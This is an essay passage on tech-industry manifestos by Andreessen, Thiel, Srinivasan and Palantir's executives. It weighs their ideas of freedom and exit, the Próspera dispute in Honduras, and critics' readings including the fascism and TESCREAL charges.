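An accelerationist might respond with the warning in Andreessen's essay that regulation could create "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". That suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among the leading companies to slow AI could protect them from one another and, if a government later made it compulsory, from everyone else too. But if the agreement limited only the most capable models, it would mainly bind the companies that made it. A startup with a weaker model could continue as before until it caught up, so a company trying to keep out new competitors would have little reason to want such a limit.

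## What do the manifestos mean by freedom, and what role do they leave the state?

Most of the manifestos' writers see themselves as defenders of freedom, and any limit on AI, whether set by governments or agreed on by companies, restricts what somebody may build. But the writers mean different things by freedom and want very different things from the state. Andreessen expects freedom to come from markets, while Peter Thiel and Balaji Srinivasan expect it to come from leaving existing states. Andreessen's firm also invests in companies that arm the American government, and Palantir's executives think engineers have a duty to help their country in this way.

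Philosophers distinguish several kinds of freedom, and three matter here. The first is freedom from interference, which a tenant has when his landlord leaves him alone. Isaiah Berlin called this "negative" liberty in 1958, and libertarians care about it most. The second is what Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), calls freedom from domination. The tenant lacks it if the landlord could evict him on a whim, and he may spend years being careful not to annoy the landlord even if the landlord never interferes with him. The third is a share in collective decisions, which the tenant has if he can vote for the people who write the law on evictions.

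### Freedom through markets

In the Manifesto, freedom depends on falling prices. Andreessen argues that when something gets cheaper, everyone who buys it in effect gets a raise, and that after enough raises people can choose for themselves how to live. He quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the President and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and adds that the same is true of the browser, the smartphone and the chatbot. This is a good point about products, but it leaves out differences in political power, such as the President's ability to start a war.

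Andreessen's claim that abundance makes up for the choices machines take away is most convincing when the gain and the loss are of the same kind and go to the same person. If a bank's software rejects a woman's mortgage application and nobody can tell her why, cheaper phones don't make up for it. A second bank with different software might, which partly supports Andreessen's faith in competition. A right to appeal might too, but a legislature would have to create it.

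Andreessen also complains that experts are "unelected, and unaccountable". Venture capitalists are unelected too, though he can answer that customers are free not to buy from the companies these investors fund. That kind of accountability gives people influence in proportion to what they can spend, rather than one vote each.

### Freedom through exit

Exit means gaining freedom by leaving a political system for a new one, instead of changing it by voting or argument. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman popularised the contrast between exit and "voice", which covers everything from complaining to voting.

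Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, made the best-known case for exit in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for a Cato Institute journal. He wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." As a student he had campaigned successfully against Stanford's speech codes, but he felt he had mostly reached people who already agreed with him. He concluded that capitalism "is not that popular with the crowd". The financial crisis confirmed this for him, because governments responded to too much debt with more debt and more government. He added that welfare recipients and women voters, two groups that had grown since 1920, were hard for libertarians to win over.

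Thiel therefore argued that libertarians should stop trying to win at politics and escape it instead, and he named three places to go. Cyberspace was available but might offer only an imaginary escape, while outer space was limitless but too far away. Floating settlements at sea, or "seasteads", were a middle option. Cavanaugh (2011), introducing an interview with Thiel, noted that Thiel had given money to the Seasteading Institute, run by Milton Friedman's grandson Patri Friedman.

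After an angry response, Thiel added that he didn't want to take the vote from anyone, but had "little hope that voting will make things better". His own examples suggest he was too pessimistic. He complained that America imprisoned people for using mild drugs, but three years later voters in Colorado and Washington legalised cannabis by referendum. He called the 1920s the last decade in which one could be genuinely optimistic about American politics, but the federal government banned the sale of alcohol throughout that decade. Democracies such as Switzerland, New Zealand and Denmark regularly rank near the top of free-market think tanks' indexes of economic freedom. Thiel has good evidence that majorities often reject libertarian policies, but it falls well short of showing that democracy and freedom can't coexist.

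Thiel described a "deadly race" between technology and politics that either could win. Unlike Andreessen, he denied that technology has a momentum of its own that will make people free.

*The Network State* sets out Srinivasan's seven-step procedure for exit. A founder gathers an online community and organises it to act together. The members start meeting in person and build an internal economy on cryptocurrency. They then pool their money to buy flats, houses and eventually towns, and link these places online. Next they hold a census that outsiders can check, to prove the size of their population, income and property. Finally, they persuade an existing government to recognise them. An earlier essay, 1729's *The Network State*, describes the result as "a polity that prizes exit above voice".

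Srinivasan's order of steps is clever, because an online group can buy a block of flats without asking anyone's permission to found a country. But the flats remain under the law of the country they stand in, so the plan depends on the last step, recognition by other states. Srinivasan thinks this is realistic because Bitcoin became a national currency. El Salvador adopted it in 2021, but stopped requiring shops to accept it in early 2025 under a deal with the International Monetary Fund. States are also slow to recognise new states that already have land. Somaliland has governed its own territory since 1991, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025.

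A network state also has a "recognized founder", according to the book's long definition, which Kling quotes in *Balaji-land*. Srinivasan says that the founder's legitimacy depends on whether people choose to follow. That protects members well when they join, but ten years later, when a member's home, savings and friends are all in the network state, leaving is much harder and the founder has less reason to listen.

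### What has anyone built?

The most advanced project is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. It is a ZEDE (the Spanish acronym for "employment and economic development zone"), where investors run much of the government, with their own tax rules, regulations and courts. The idea came from the economist Paul Romer, who proposed building "charter cities" in poor countries and is one of the "patron saints" Andreessen names.

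Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile account, describes how the zones became law. The Supreme Court struck down a first version in October 2012. That December, Congress removed four of the five judges on the court's constitutional panel, and in January it amended the constitution to create the zones. Romer had already left the project, complaining about a lack of transparency. Thiel had recommended escaping from politics, but Próspera, whose investors include funds associated with him and with Sam Altman, owes its legal existence to an unusually aggressive use of political power.

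Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the law in 2022. That December Próspera filed a claim at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, as ICSID's *Honduras Próspera Inc. et al v. Republic of Honduras* records. It asked for $10.775 billion, about a third of what Honduras produces in a year. In 2024 the company said that over $120 million of American investment was at risk and that 235 businesses would be destroyed, according to the Pacific Research Institute's *Free cities in Honduras under attack by left-wing regime*. The claim is roughly 90 times that investment, so it must rest mainly on profits the company expected to make.

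Próspera's general counsel told Inside Climate News that the company would still negotiate and that Honduras could avoid paying by honouring its 50-year guarantee (*In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*). This argument has some merit, because investors won't build anything that takes decades to pay off if each new government can cancel the terms. But the guarantee was meant to bind voters for half a century, including voters not yet born, to a law whose first version their court had rejected.

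In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. Sarmiento (2026) explains in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* that the ruling applies from the day the law was passed. In Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025), the company's lawyers call the court "stacked". That may be true, but the zones exist because an earlier Congress removed judges who were an obstacle to them.

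Honduras had left ICSID in 2024, but the case continued. The tribunal refused to make the company go through the Honduran courts first. Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* criticises that decision in part. A new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March 2026, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026), and the country's membership resumed in August.

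Cruz (2026) wrote in September, in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, that the zones "remain legally void". That same month, Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. Sarmiento reports that the Honduran state's chief lawyer said he was considering legal action but hadn't ruled out a settlement. Próspera was created under Honduran law but no longer has a valid basis in it. It is still operating and is suing Honduras.

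The other projects have achieved less. Praxis, an American company that wants to found a new city, announced $525 million of financing in October 2024, but it could draw most of the money only as it met certain conditions. It considered sites in the Mediterranean, in Greenland and on the California coast, but had built no city by the end of 2025. Srinivasan opened his Network School in 2024 in a hotel in Forest City, Malaysia, where it is subject to Malaysian law.

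In the United States, Donald Trump proposed a contest in March 2023 to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. Two years later a lobbying group with links to Próspera was promoting bills to create zones where companies could test drugs or build reactors without the usual federal approvals. Congress had passed none of them by the end of 2025. Congress could also repeal any such law later, as the Honduran Congress did.

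### Does exit escape democracy?

Critics say that exit lets rich people avoid rules that everyone else has to obey. Libertarians reply that leaving is more meaningful consent than voting. One vote almost never decides a national election, while a person who moves changes all the laws they live under. Most people never agreed to the laws of the country they were born in, but a resident of a private city signs a contract. Democracies already let people emigrate, and few people think it is unfair to the French when someone moves from France to Canada.

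Patri Friedman adds that exit helps the people who stay. According to Cato Unbound's summary of his lead essay, to which Thiel was responding, Friedman argued that working libertarian societies would persuade more people than advocacy does and would put competitive pressure on governments to reform. China offers some support for this. It opened a special economic zone in Shenzhen in 1980, let markets operate there, and extended much of what worked to the rest of the country.

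Hirschman, however, found that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they faced competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of complaining, and losing them did little harm to the railway, which could rely on public money. A government might respond to the loss of its most demanding citizens in the same way. Whether exit improves the place left behind probably depends on whether its rulers suffer when people leave.

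The libertarian reply works for emigration and for a seastead in empty ocean. It is weaker for Próspera, because the project changed who governs part of Honduras, which also mattered to Hondurans who never signed anything. People in Crawfish Rock, the village next to Próspera, feared that the state would take their land for the zone, though the company said it would never ask for this. The contract also gives residents limited power. The company appoints four of the nine members of the zone's council, enough to block any decision that requires a two-thirds majority.

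### Investing in national strength

Andreessen Horowitz has also put money into strengthening the American state. In January 2022 its partner Katherine Boyle announced a practice called American Dynamism, which backs companies that serve the national interest in fields such as defence, aerospace, manufacturing and public safety. It has invested in Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons; Hadrian, which runs automated factories for machine parts; and Flock Safety, whose cameras record licence plates for the police. In January 2026 the firm raised $15 billion, including roughly $1.2 billion for American Dynamism.

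In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen writes that technologically strong democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". On this view, people can't enjoy freedom from interference if a foreign dictatorship can threaten them. Classical liberals have long accepted this, and Adam Smith listed defence as the first duty of the state.

The practice also depends on private investors taking financial risks, which a free-market economist would like. Traditional defence contractors often work on "cost-plus" terms, under which the government pays their costs and adds a profit, so they have little reason to save money. A startup can develop a weapon with its investors' money and offer it at a fixed price, so the investors, rather than taxpayers, bear the loss if it fails. Boeing similarly had to absorb about $2 billion of losses on its Starliner spacecraft because it had agreed a fixed price with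 NASA.

But this market has essentially one customer, whose budget Congress sets, so an investor can profit by lobbying for more spending as well as by backing better products. Some of the products also reduce freedom from interference at home. A network of licence-plate cameras may well help the police catch thieves, but it also records where many innocent people drive.

### A debt to the country

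The executives of Palantir, a contractor rather than an investment firm, ask the most of citizens. Over a weekend in April 2026, the company posted on X 22 points from Karp and Zamiska's book, *The Technological Republic*. The post had 32 million views within days, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Karp and Zamiska first argue in *The Technological Republic, in brief* that the technology industry has "a moral debt" to the United States, which helped it to succeed, and that its engineers must therefore take part in the nation's defence. They reason that the American government paid for much of the early research, and that the industry forgot this and turned to building apps. That history is sound, but it doesn't establish that engineers must work on weapons, since someone could also repay a debt to the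 public through higher taxes or by working on vaccines. Selling software to the government at a profit is also a slightly odd way to repay it, though soldiers are paid too and people still call their work service.

On AI weapons, they write that the question is "who will build them and for what purpose", because America's adversaries won't pause for "theatrical debates". The history of biological weapons partly supports them. President Nixon gave these weapons up in 1969, while the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then secretly built a huge programme. But the United States was probably no less safe, since it had other ways to deter an attack. And citizens can hardly decide what AI weapons are for without the kind of debate the two men dismiss.

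Karp and Zamiska also call national service "a universal duty" and suggest moving away from an all-volunteer force. To a libertarian, this is about the most serious interference a state can commit short of prison. Milton Friedman served on the commission that recommended ending the draft. Karp and Zamiska want something like the draft back on democratic grounds, arguing that a country should fight only if everyone shares the risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez traces the idea to Charles Rangel, a Democratic congressman who thought politicians would be slower to start wars if their own children might have to fight.

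The point about culture caused the most anger. Karp and Zamiska write that some cultures have produced "wonders" while others have proven "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful", and they reject a "hollow pluralism". Judging practices is reasonable, and nobody should have to be neutral about slavery, but they condemn whole cultures without naming any, so readers cannot check the claim. The remark also came from a company that had won a $30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS, a system that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) identify noncitizens and track deportations.

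DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that the economist Yanis Varoufakis and Cas Mudde, who studies populism, both condemned the post, and that Mudde called it pure "technofascism". "Militarist" or "nationalist" would be more accurate. The post's praise of hard power, national culture and universal service makes the criticism understandable. But the post also calls for more forgiveness in public life, more tolerance of religion and less gloating over defeated enemies, and none of its points proposes silencing opponents or ending elections.

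In a press report reposted on the blog antovale04, Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, makes the more precise objection that Palantir's revenue depends on the politics it advocates. The same report quotes Shaun Maguire of the venture firm Sequoia, who called the points "brilliant" and placed Palantir at the "ideological center".

In a 2019 *Washington Post* article, Karp defended Palantir's work for ICE by arguing that elected governments should make policy and that technology executives shouldn't overrule them by refusing to work for them. This is a serious democratic argument. Palantir has worked for ICE since 2011, under presidents of both parties, and it would be a problem if contractors could veto a country's laws. But the argument is hard to reconcile with a later company post that recommends changes to policy on the draft and on the rearmament of Germany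 and Japan, and to national culture. Karp can say that he is only offering opinions that voters may ignore, but unlike most voters, he runs a company whose software the army, the CIA and police forces rely on.

That reliance raises the question of freedom from domination. Karp has said that Palantir has "Marxist overtones", and Stanciuc (2026), in *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp*, replies that this idea, taken seriously, counts against Palantir itself, because the company owns the infrastructure. Palantir seems to recognize the danger when it comes from other companies. In July 2026 it published nine points on "AI sovereignty", urging institutions to own their data and their AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto takes aim at the labs*, points out that this principle also helps sell Palantir's products.

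### One ideology or several?

OKO.press' *Manifest technofaszyzmu?* (2026) argues that Palantir's text is one variant of a coherent ideology that Silicon Valley's bosses share and that has spread from podcasts to the White House. The personal ties are close. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a government contractor, in 2003, before he wrote about escaping politics. He and Andreessen have backed Pronomos, Patri Friedman's fund for new cities, which invested in Próspera and Praxis.

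The positions themselves differ a great deal in which freedoms they protect:

| Position | Freedom from interference | Freedom from private domination | Share in collective decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Manifesto | Wants the state to leave builders and buyers alone | Relies on competition | Barely discusses it |
| Thiel and Srinivasan | Main aim | Relies on the right to leave | Replaces voting with a choice of where to live |
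| American Dynamism | Guards against foreign threats; some products watch citizens | Funds rivals to the big contractors | Leaves policy to elected governments, its customers |
| Palantir's 22 points | Would restrict it through national service | Not addressed | Wants everyone to share the risks of war; dismisses some debate about weapons |

Thiel's essay and Karp's points conflict so directly that nobody can follow both. If the best engineers move to a private city, they can't also serve the country that trained them, and a government that drafts its citizens can't let them opt out by joining an online community. Andreessen's position is consistent and falls somewhere between theirs. He wants a strong military and a state that otherwise stays out of the way.

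The writers agree more about who should act than about what the state is for. All give the leading role to founders and engineers, and all are impatient with having to persuade people who disagree. They write least about freedom from private domination, perhaps because the private power would often be their own. They also need more from governments than the word "libertarian" suggests. Próspera needed a constitutional amendment, a freedom city would need an act of Congress, and Anduril and Palantir need contracts.

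## How were the manifestos received?

Andreessen's Manifesto has probably drawn more criticism than any of the other texts, and the first replies appeared within a day. But many founders and investors liked it. Tobias Lütke, who co-founded the online-shop company Shopify, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Steven Sinofsky, an investor who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, all praised it. All three had business ties to Andreessen. He and Lütke both sat on Coinbase's board, and Sinofsky was a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Their praise may well have been sincere, but it mostly shows that Andreessen's colleagues agreed with him. Pethokoukis, who interviewed Andreessen for Faster, Please!, said he had yet to find a word in the Manifesto that he disagreed with.

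Other people in the industry thought Andreessen had hurt a good cause. Axios said he had "jumped the shark" near the end. *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (Jones, 2023) described the effort to rescue the idea from his "hallucination of a manifesto".

In *On the Edge* (2024), Nate Silver reported agreeing with 84% of the roughly 108 statements in Andreessen's manifesto, or about 91 of them. He thought the other 17 or so were exaggerations. His tally helps to explain how the manifesto could please and annoy so many people. But it gives "We believe in the truth" the same weight as the claim that slowing AI is a form of murder, so a reader could accept the same 91 statements and still oppose nearly everything Andreessen wants governments to do.

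Several critics also found most of the text unobjectionable. Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, called the passage on the strength of liberal democracies "definitely true", but said that a century of foreign-policy essays had made the same point. 404 Media called the manifesto a "mostly tame, libertarian argument" and found the timing more interesting, because Andreessen published it just as people were taking sides over AI.

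### Is it a creed?

Farrell criticizes the Manifesto as a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress", after the statement of faith that many Christians recite in church. *The Singularity is Nigh!* explains that Saint-Simon proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct the sciences. Hayek later took some pleasure in describing how Saint-Simon's followers split into feuding sects. Farrell thinks AI's engineers are now splitting in a similar way, with one sect worshipping progress and the other terrified of godlike machines.

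He also compares it to the prosperity gospel, the belief that God rewards the faithful with wealth, because it assures investors that making money will certainly do good. The economic historian Adam Tooze also heard an echo of Christianity in "We believe" and called the result a "faith-based view of history". He likened it to Whig history, which describes the past as steady progress towards the present.

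But Andreessen gives reasons for many of his beliefs, and people can check them. His economic claims are partly right. The comparison with Saint-Simon is also loose, because Saint-Simon wanted a council to direct progress and Andreessen wants prices to do it. One engineer who commented on Farrell's essay asked him to leave engineers out of it and call this the entrepreneurs' religion. Another reader mostly agreed with Farrell, but thought Andreessen was reacting to an equally foolish habit of assuming the worst about every new technology.

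The charge is strongest against Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve any material problem. No evidence could count against this, because a believer can always say that an unsolved problem needs more technology. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* (2023), Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, wrote that reading the Manifesto felt like being told it was 1993 again. The optimists of the 1990s had promised that technology would solve environmental problems, and Karpf asked how long everyone was supposed to "clap-and-wait".

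Karpf admits that clean technology has made real progress, though he could have given it more credit. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. But German and Chinese subsidies created much of the demand that brought the price down, so the record is better evidence that technology helps enormously than that technology and markets are enough.

Andreessen also says he would rather have questions without answers than "answers that can't be questioned", a line he credits to the physicist Richard Feynman. He nevertheless blocked Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel criticised his views on AI.

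### Does it serve his investments?

Karpf's other objection, in *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* (2023), is that techno-optimism is political in a narrow sense, because its supporters want governments to tax venture capital as little as possible and leave the companies it funds alone. He gives two examples from Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio. Civitai, a marketplace for AI models, had introduced "bounties" that let users earn money by making sexual deepfakes of people who hadn't consented. Axie Infinity, an online game, promised players an income in cryptocurrency. Karpf calls it a Ponzi scheme, meaning that it paid earlier players with later players' money, and says it seriously harmed thousands of people in the Philippines. He argues that legislators are looking harder at the firm's companies because they have been paying attention, not out of pessimism.

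Karpf also thinks Andreessen is too rich to need to persuade anyone. The Manifesto tells founders where Andreessen and his friends stand, and anyone who wants their money knows "what positions to adopt". This is plausible and would explain why Andreessen made so little effort to persuade doubters, but Karpf names no founder who changed position to get funding.

Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, writes that Silicon Valley's philosophies all seem to suit people who are becoming very rich. She asks where the former billionaires are who adopted one of these philosophies and concluded that their fortunes were indefensible. She concedes that some effective altruists give away a lot of money and live modestly. She also thinks Andreessen really wants to return to a time when people revered founders without question. He comes close to saying so himself when he writes that society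 "properly glorified" technology until recently.

A financial motive doesn't make Andreessen wrong, and there is some evidence that his manifesto wasn't simply an advertisement for his investments. His firm had raised more than $7 billion for cryptocurrency funds, yet Roberts (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Manifesto' is a 5,000-word rant*, pointed out that Andreessen never mentions crypto, which an advertisement probably would have done. However, a general case against regulation helps crypto companies even if it doesn't mention them.

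Andreessen's beliefs and investments usually agree, so a case in which they don't is more useful. A reader of Farrell's essay found one in Atherton, the very expensive Californian town where Andreessen lives. In 2020 Andreessen had complained that America didn't build enough housing. When Atherton considered allowing just over 100 homes in multifamily buildings, his wife sent the town an "IMMENSE objection", saying that the plans would massively reduce the value of their home and their neighbours'. Press reports said that Andreessen had tried to stop the plans too. One housing dispute is little evidence of his views on AI, but it suggests that his enthusiasm for building weakens when he would bear the cost.

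### Does it echo fascism?

Andreessen's most alarming sentence is adapted from Marinetti's *The Futurist Manifesto* (1909), which says that "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown", so that they bow before man. Andreessen changes only the first word, to "Technology". He says he is paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place" but doesn't say whose. Readers can work it out only from his list of patron saints, which includes Marinetti without comment.

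The omission matters because of what Marinetti did next. In 1919 he co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, the first programme of Benito Mussolini's movement. The editors who reprinted Marinetti's *The Foundation and Manifesto of Futurism* (1909) say that his nationalism led him into a lifelong relationship with Mussolini's Fascism. The two authors' positions are easier to judge side by side:

| Subject | Marinetti, 1909 | Andreessen, 2023 |
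|---|---|---|
| Struggle | Beauty exists only there | Repeats the sentence |
| Machines | Finds a racing car more beautiful than a famous Greek statue | Praises the "eros" of the train, the car and the skyscraper |
| War | Wants to glorify it as the world's only cure | Wants strong armed forces to protect liberal democracies |
| Women | Declares contempt for them and wants to fight feminism | Says that technology is open to people of any gender |
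| The past | Wants to demolish museums and libraries | Admires earlier inventors and says that we owe the past |
| Authority | Praises patriotism and militarism, but also the destructiveness of anarchists | Lists authoritarianism among his enemies |

Andreessen shares Marinetti's excitement about machines, danger and struggle, but he disagrees with most of his politics. He can't agree with all of his patron saints, because they also include the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who went to prison for opposing the First World War, while Marinetti campaigned for Italy to join it.

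The Manifesto isn't a fascist programme, but the style it borrows from Marinetti still does some harm. A "violent assault" on the unknown is harmless if it means curing a disease. But Andreessen soon lists his enemies, and he includes the work of people who merely want to check whether a product is safe. He could have acknowledged in one sentence that Marinetti became a Fascist.

Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* offered a better label than fascism, "reactionary futurism". In *The Reactionary Futurism of Marc Andreessen*, Klein (2023) argued that Andreessen's views on technology were crude but ordinary, and that the text stood out for combining a reactionary's gloom about modern society with a futurist's optimism. The label fits because Andreessen describes sixty years of demoralisation and then promises that our descendants will live in the stars.

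*The Rise of Techno-authoritarianism*, an essay in The Atlantic (2024), called the ideology of Silicon Valley as a whole "authoritarian technocracy." It accused the technology elite of reckless social engineering and of pushing "luxury beliefs" on everyone else, repeating insults Andreessen had aimed at academics. This is a fair criticism of unaccountable power, but "authoritarian" usually describes governments that suppress their opponents.

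### What about people whom technology harms?

Elizabeth Spiers, another *New York Times* writer, called the Manifesto "rambling and often contradictory" and thought it had the pathos of the Unabomber's manifesto without the coherence. (The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against industrial society.) A post on the blog Pixel Envy, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023), makes the more useful argument that Andreessen counts deaths AI could have prevented as a form of murder but says nothing similar about deaths from too little oversight. He blames a regulator who delays self-driving cars for the crashes that follow, but has no comparable word for what a company does when it releases an unsafe car.

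Current Affairs' *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) accuses the philosophy of promoting indifference to suffering. Andreessen invites the accusation by calling "victim mentality" a curse and writing that "we are not victims". He may mean this only as advice to people who build things, who do need to recover from failure, but it is poor advice for a woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself on a website she has never used. Trust and safety staff are the people most likely to help her, and Andreessen lists "trust and safety" among the names of what he sees as a campaign against technology.

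Andreessen's defenders can say that technology helps poor and marginalised people most, a subject he and Horowitz discussed in their conversation about the Manifesto. People also often choose a new way of life over the old one, even when the new one is hard. A reader of Farrell remembered someone telling his father that the natural way to live was close to the land, among family. The father replied that his grandparents had lived like that in Quebec, and that was why they came to America to work in the mills.

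Another reader pointed out that power looms let employers replace men with lower-paid women and children, so whole families had to work in the mills to keep their standard of living. Both stories can be true, since the mills rescued some families and ruined others. Even the family from Quebec, who liked the mills, would presumably have preferred safer ones.

The physicist Mark Buchanan made a similar point in *Nature Physics* in February 2024. Buchanan is a techno-optimist too, but he thinks that every technology has consequences and that someone has to deal with them. His examples include work on safer ways to make and recycle plastic. Researchers often pursue this work in the name of sustainability, which Andreessen lists among his enemies.

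In a later essay, Buchanan, in *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?*, took on Andreessen's wish to give everyone a thousand times the energy that people in rich countries use today. He estimated that this would warm the planet about 30 times faster than it is warming now and kill everyone within a few years. A rough calculation supports him. People in rich countries use energy at an average rate of about 5 kilowatts each, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. For 8 billion people,

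8 billion × 5 kW × 1,000 = 40,000 terawatts

That is nearly 80 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet gains only about 1 watt per square metre more than it loses, and that is enough to cause the present warming. If anything, Buchanan's figure is too low. Carbon-free nuclear power would not help, because the heat itself is the problem.

Andreessen wrote that energy "need not expand to the detriment of the natural environment", but on Earth there is a limit to how far it can expand without doing such harm. He would have found this limit by doing some of the risk management he objects to. He could still defend the ambition itself by answering that he gave no date and that much of this energy might be used on other planets.

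### Does it belong to a larger family?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think the Manifesto's ideas belong to a larger group. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they say share founders, ideas and roots in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Their main paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The Manifesto fits some of the seven much better than others:

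| Movement | Central idea | Andreessen's position |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind | Wants machines to augment human intelligence |
| Extropianism | An optimistic, largely libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s | Close in spirit |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will surpass human intelligence and transform everything | Expects an "intelligence takeoff" |
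| Cosmism (modern) | Intelligence should spread through the universe | Wants people to settle other planets |
| Rationalism | Better reasoning can improve decisions and help prevent an AI catastrophe | Rejects the fear of catastrophe |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning should guide how people do good | Rejects many members' worry about existential risk |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a moral priority | Hopes for a huge future population but treats "existential risk" as a bad idea |

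Gebru and Torres argue that people in all these movements use an imagined paradise or apocalypse to justify building AI now, and pay too little attention to its present harms, such as biased algorithms. The Nation's *Silicon Valley's Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* summarises the shared belief as a promise of wonders if nobody gets in the way of the powerful. Jag Bhalla and Nathan J. Robinson call the Manifesto a "perfect example" in their Current Affairs article.

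Members of these movements mostly dislike the label TESCREAL. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, objected that it treats several philosophies as a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, though he was apparently in league with them. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups incompatible beliefs. Even Adam Becker, a science writer very critical of these ideas, describes the ideology as "sprawling and ill defined", according to Lawfare.

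Gebru and Torres are right that these people have things in common. Many of them read the same science fiction and expect AI to decide humanity's future. But the term is a poor guide to what they want governments to do. It puts Andreessen in the same group as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of advanced AI because he expects it to kill everyone. It's also odd to accuse effective altruists as a group of ignoring the present, since many of them pay for malaria nets.

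The label is still in use, but Maréchal (2026) reports in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that the acronym puts off colleagues in civil society. Maréchal offers alternatives, including Becker's "ideology of technological salvation", but prefers "AI cult" and "technofascism". These two terms are easier to remember than the acronym, but no better at distinguishing people who want to speed up AI from those who want to slow it down.

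### Academic readings

Some political theorists are more interested in how Andreessen's text might bring people together than in whether he is right. They draw on Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe's *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), which argued that no political demand belongs permanently to one group. A climate activist and a mining company can both ask for more nuclear reactors, for example, but the meaning of the demand changes with the other demands people attach to it. Laclau and Mouffe called this joining of demands "articulation".

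People with different demands can become allies if they believe the same enemy is blocking all their demands. Laclau called the result a "chain of equivalence". As e-flux's *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* explains, he had in mind ordinary people uniting against an elite. An alliance has achieved "hegemony" if it succeeds so well that its view passes for common sense.

Andreessen similarly gives founders and investors a common enemy. Someone waiting for permission to build a reactor, someone who fears a pause on AI, and someone angry at the moderators who deleted a post have little in common, but he tells them that a single campaign against technology is behind all their troubles. His list of enemies makes sense as a way to recruit allies, though it makes little sense as a classification.

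In *Articulating the Future*, a master's thesis at Loyola University Chicago, Yeomans (2026) applies the theory to the Manifesto and argues that Andreessen turned Silicon Valley's techno-optimism into a radical new accelerationism, which Yeomans calls "t/opt". The main examples are Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who dislike each other but, Yeomans argues, have both come to share this ideology. A paper for the Midwest Political Science Association's 2026 conference uses the same theory and also finds a radical shift in the AI industry's ideology.

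The theory explains how the Manifesto could unite people, but a close reading of the text can't show that it did. Musk had signed the letter calling for a pause in March 2023 and founded his own AI company that summer, before the Manifesto appeared. Both he and Altman had financial reasons, worth billions of dollars, to favour building AI regardless of what Andreessen wrote.

Yeomans also compares the Manifesto with the 2008 paper in which the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto proposed Bitcoin, and argues that Nakamoto's text divided finance while Andreessen's united the leaders of AI. It matters at least as much that Nakamoto's readers could join the movement by running the system he described on their own computers, while Andreessen's readers could mostly only agree with him.

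### From a joke to a reference

Many writers ridiculed the Manifesto in October 2023. Gizmodo compared it to a famous 1962 statement by student radicals, as rewritten by "cash-addled businessmen". In *Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto as Redaction Poetry*, the artist Ben Grosser (2023) explains that the day after it appeared, he blacked out words until a poem was left, rather than rebutting it point by point. Pixel Envy called it a useful guide to what elite venture capitalists believed in 2023, "and little more".

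Writers continued to draw on Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in the years after its publication. Kim Scott used it in an October 2024 *New York Times* essay about Donald Trump's rise in Silicon Valley. By 2026, academics were citing it to show what believers in advanced AI hope for. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) quotes Andreessen's description of AI as "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" to illustrate the belief that AI will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Farrell, who still disagrees with Andreessen, now uses him as a standard example of this belief.

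The Manifesto has also become part of a genre. In *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, Faisal Hoque groups it with essays by Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and with Palantir's 22 points. Hoque finds it strange that such powerful men write manifestos, because the form traditionally belongs to outsiders. Belgium expelled Karl Marx shortly after *The Communist Manifesto* came out, whereas these men run some of the richest institutions in the world.

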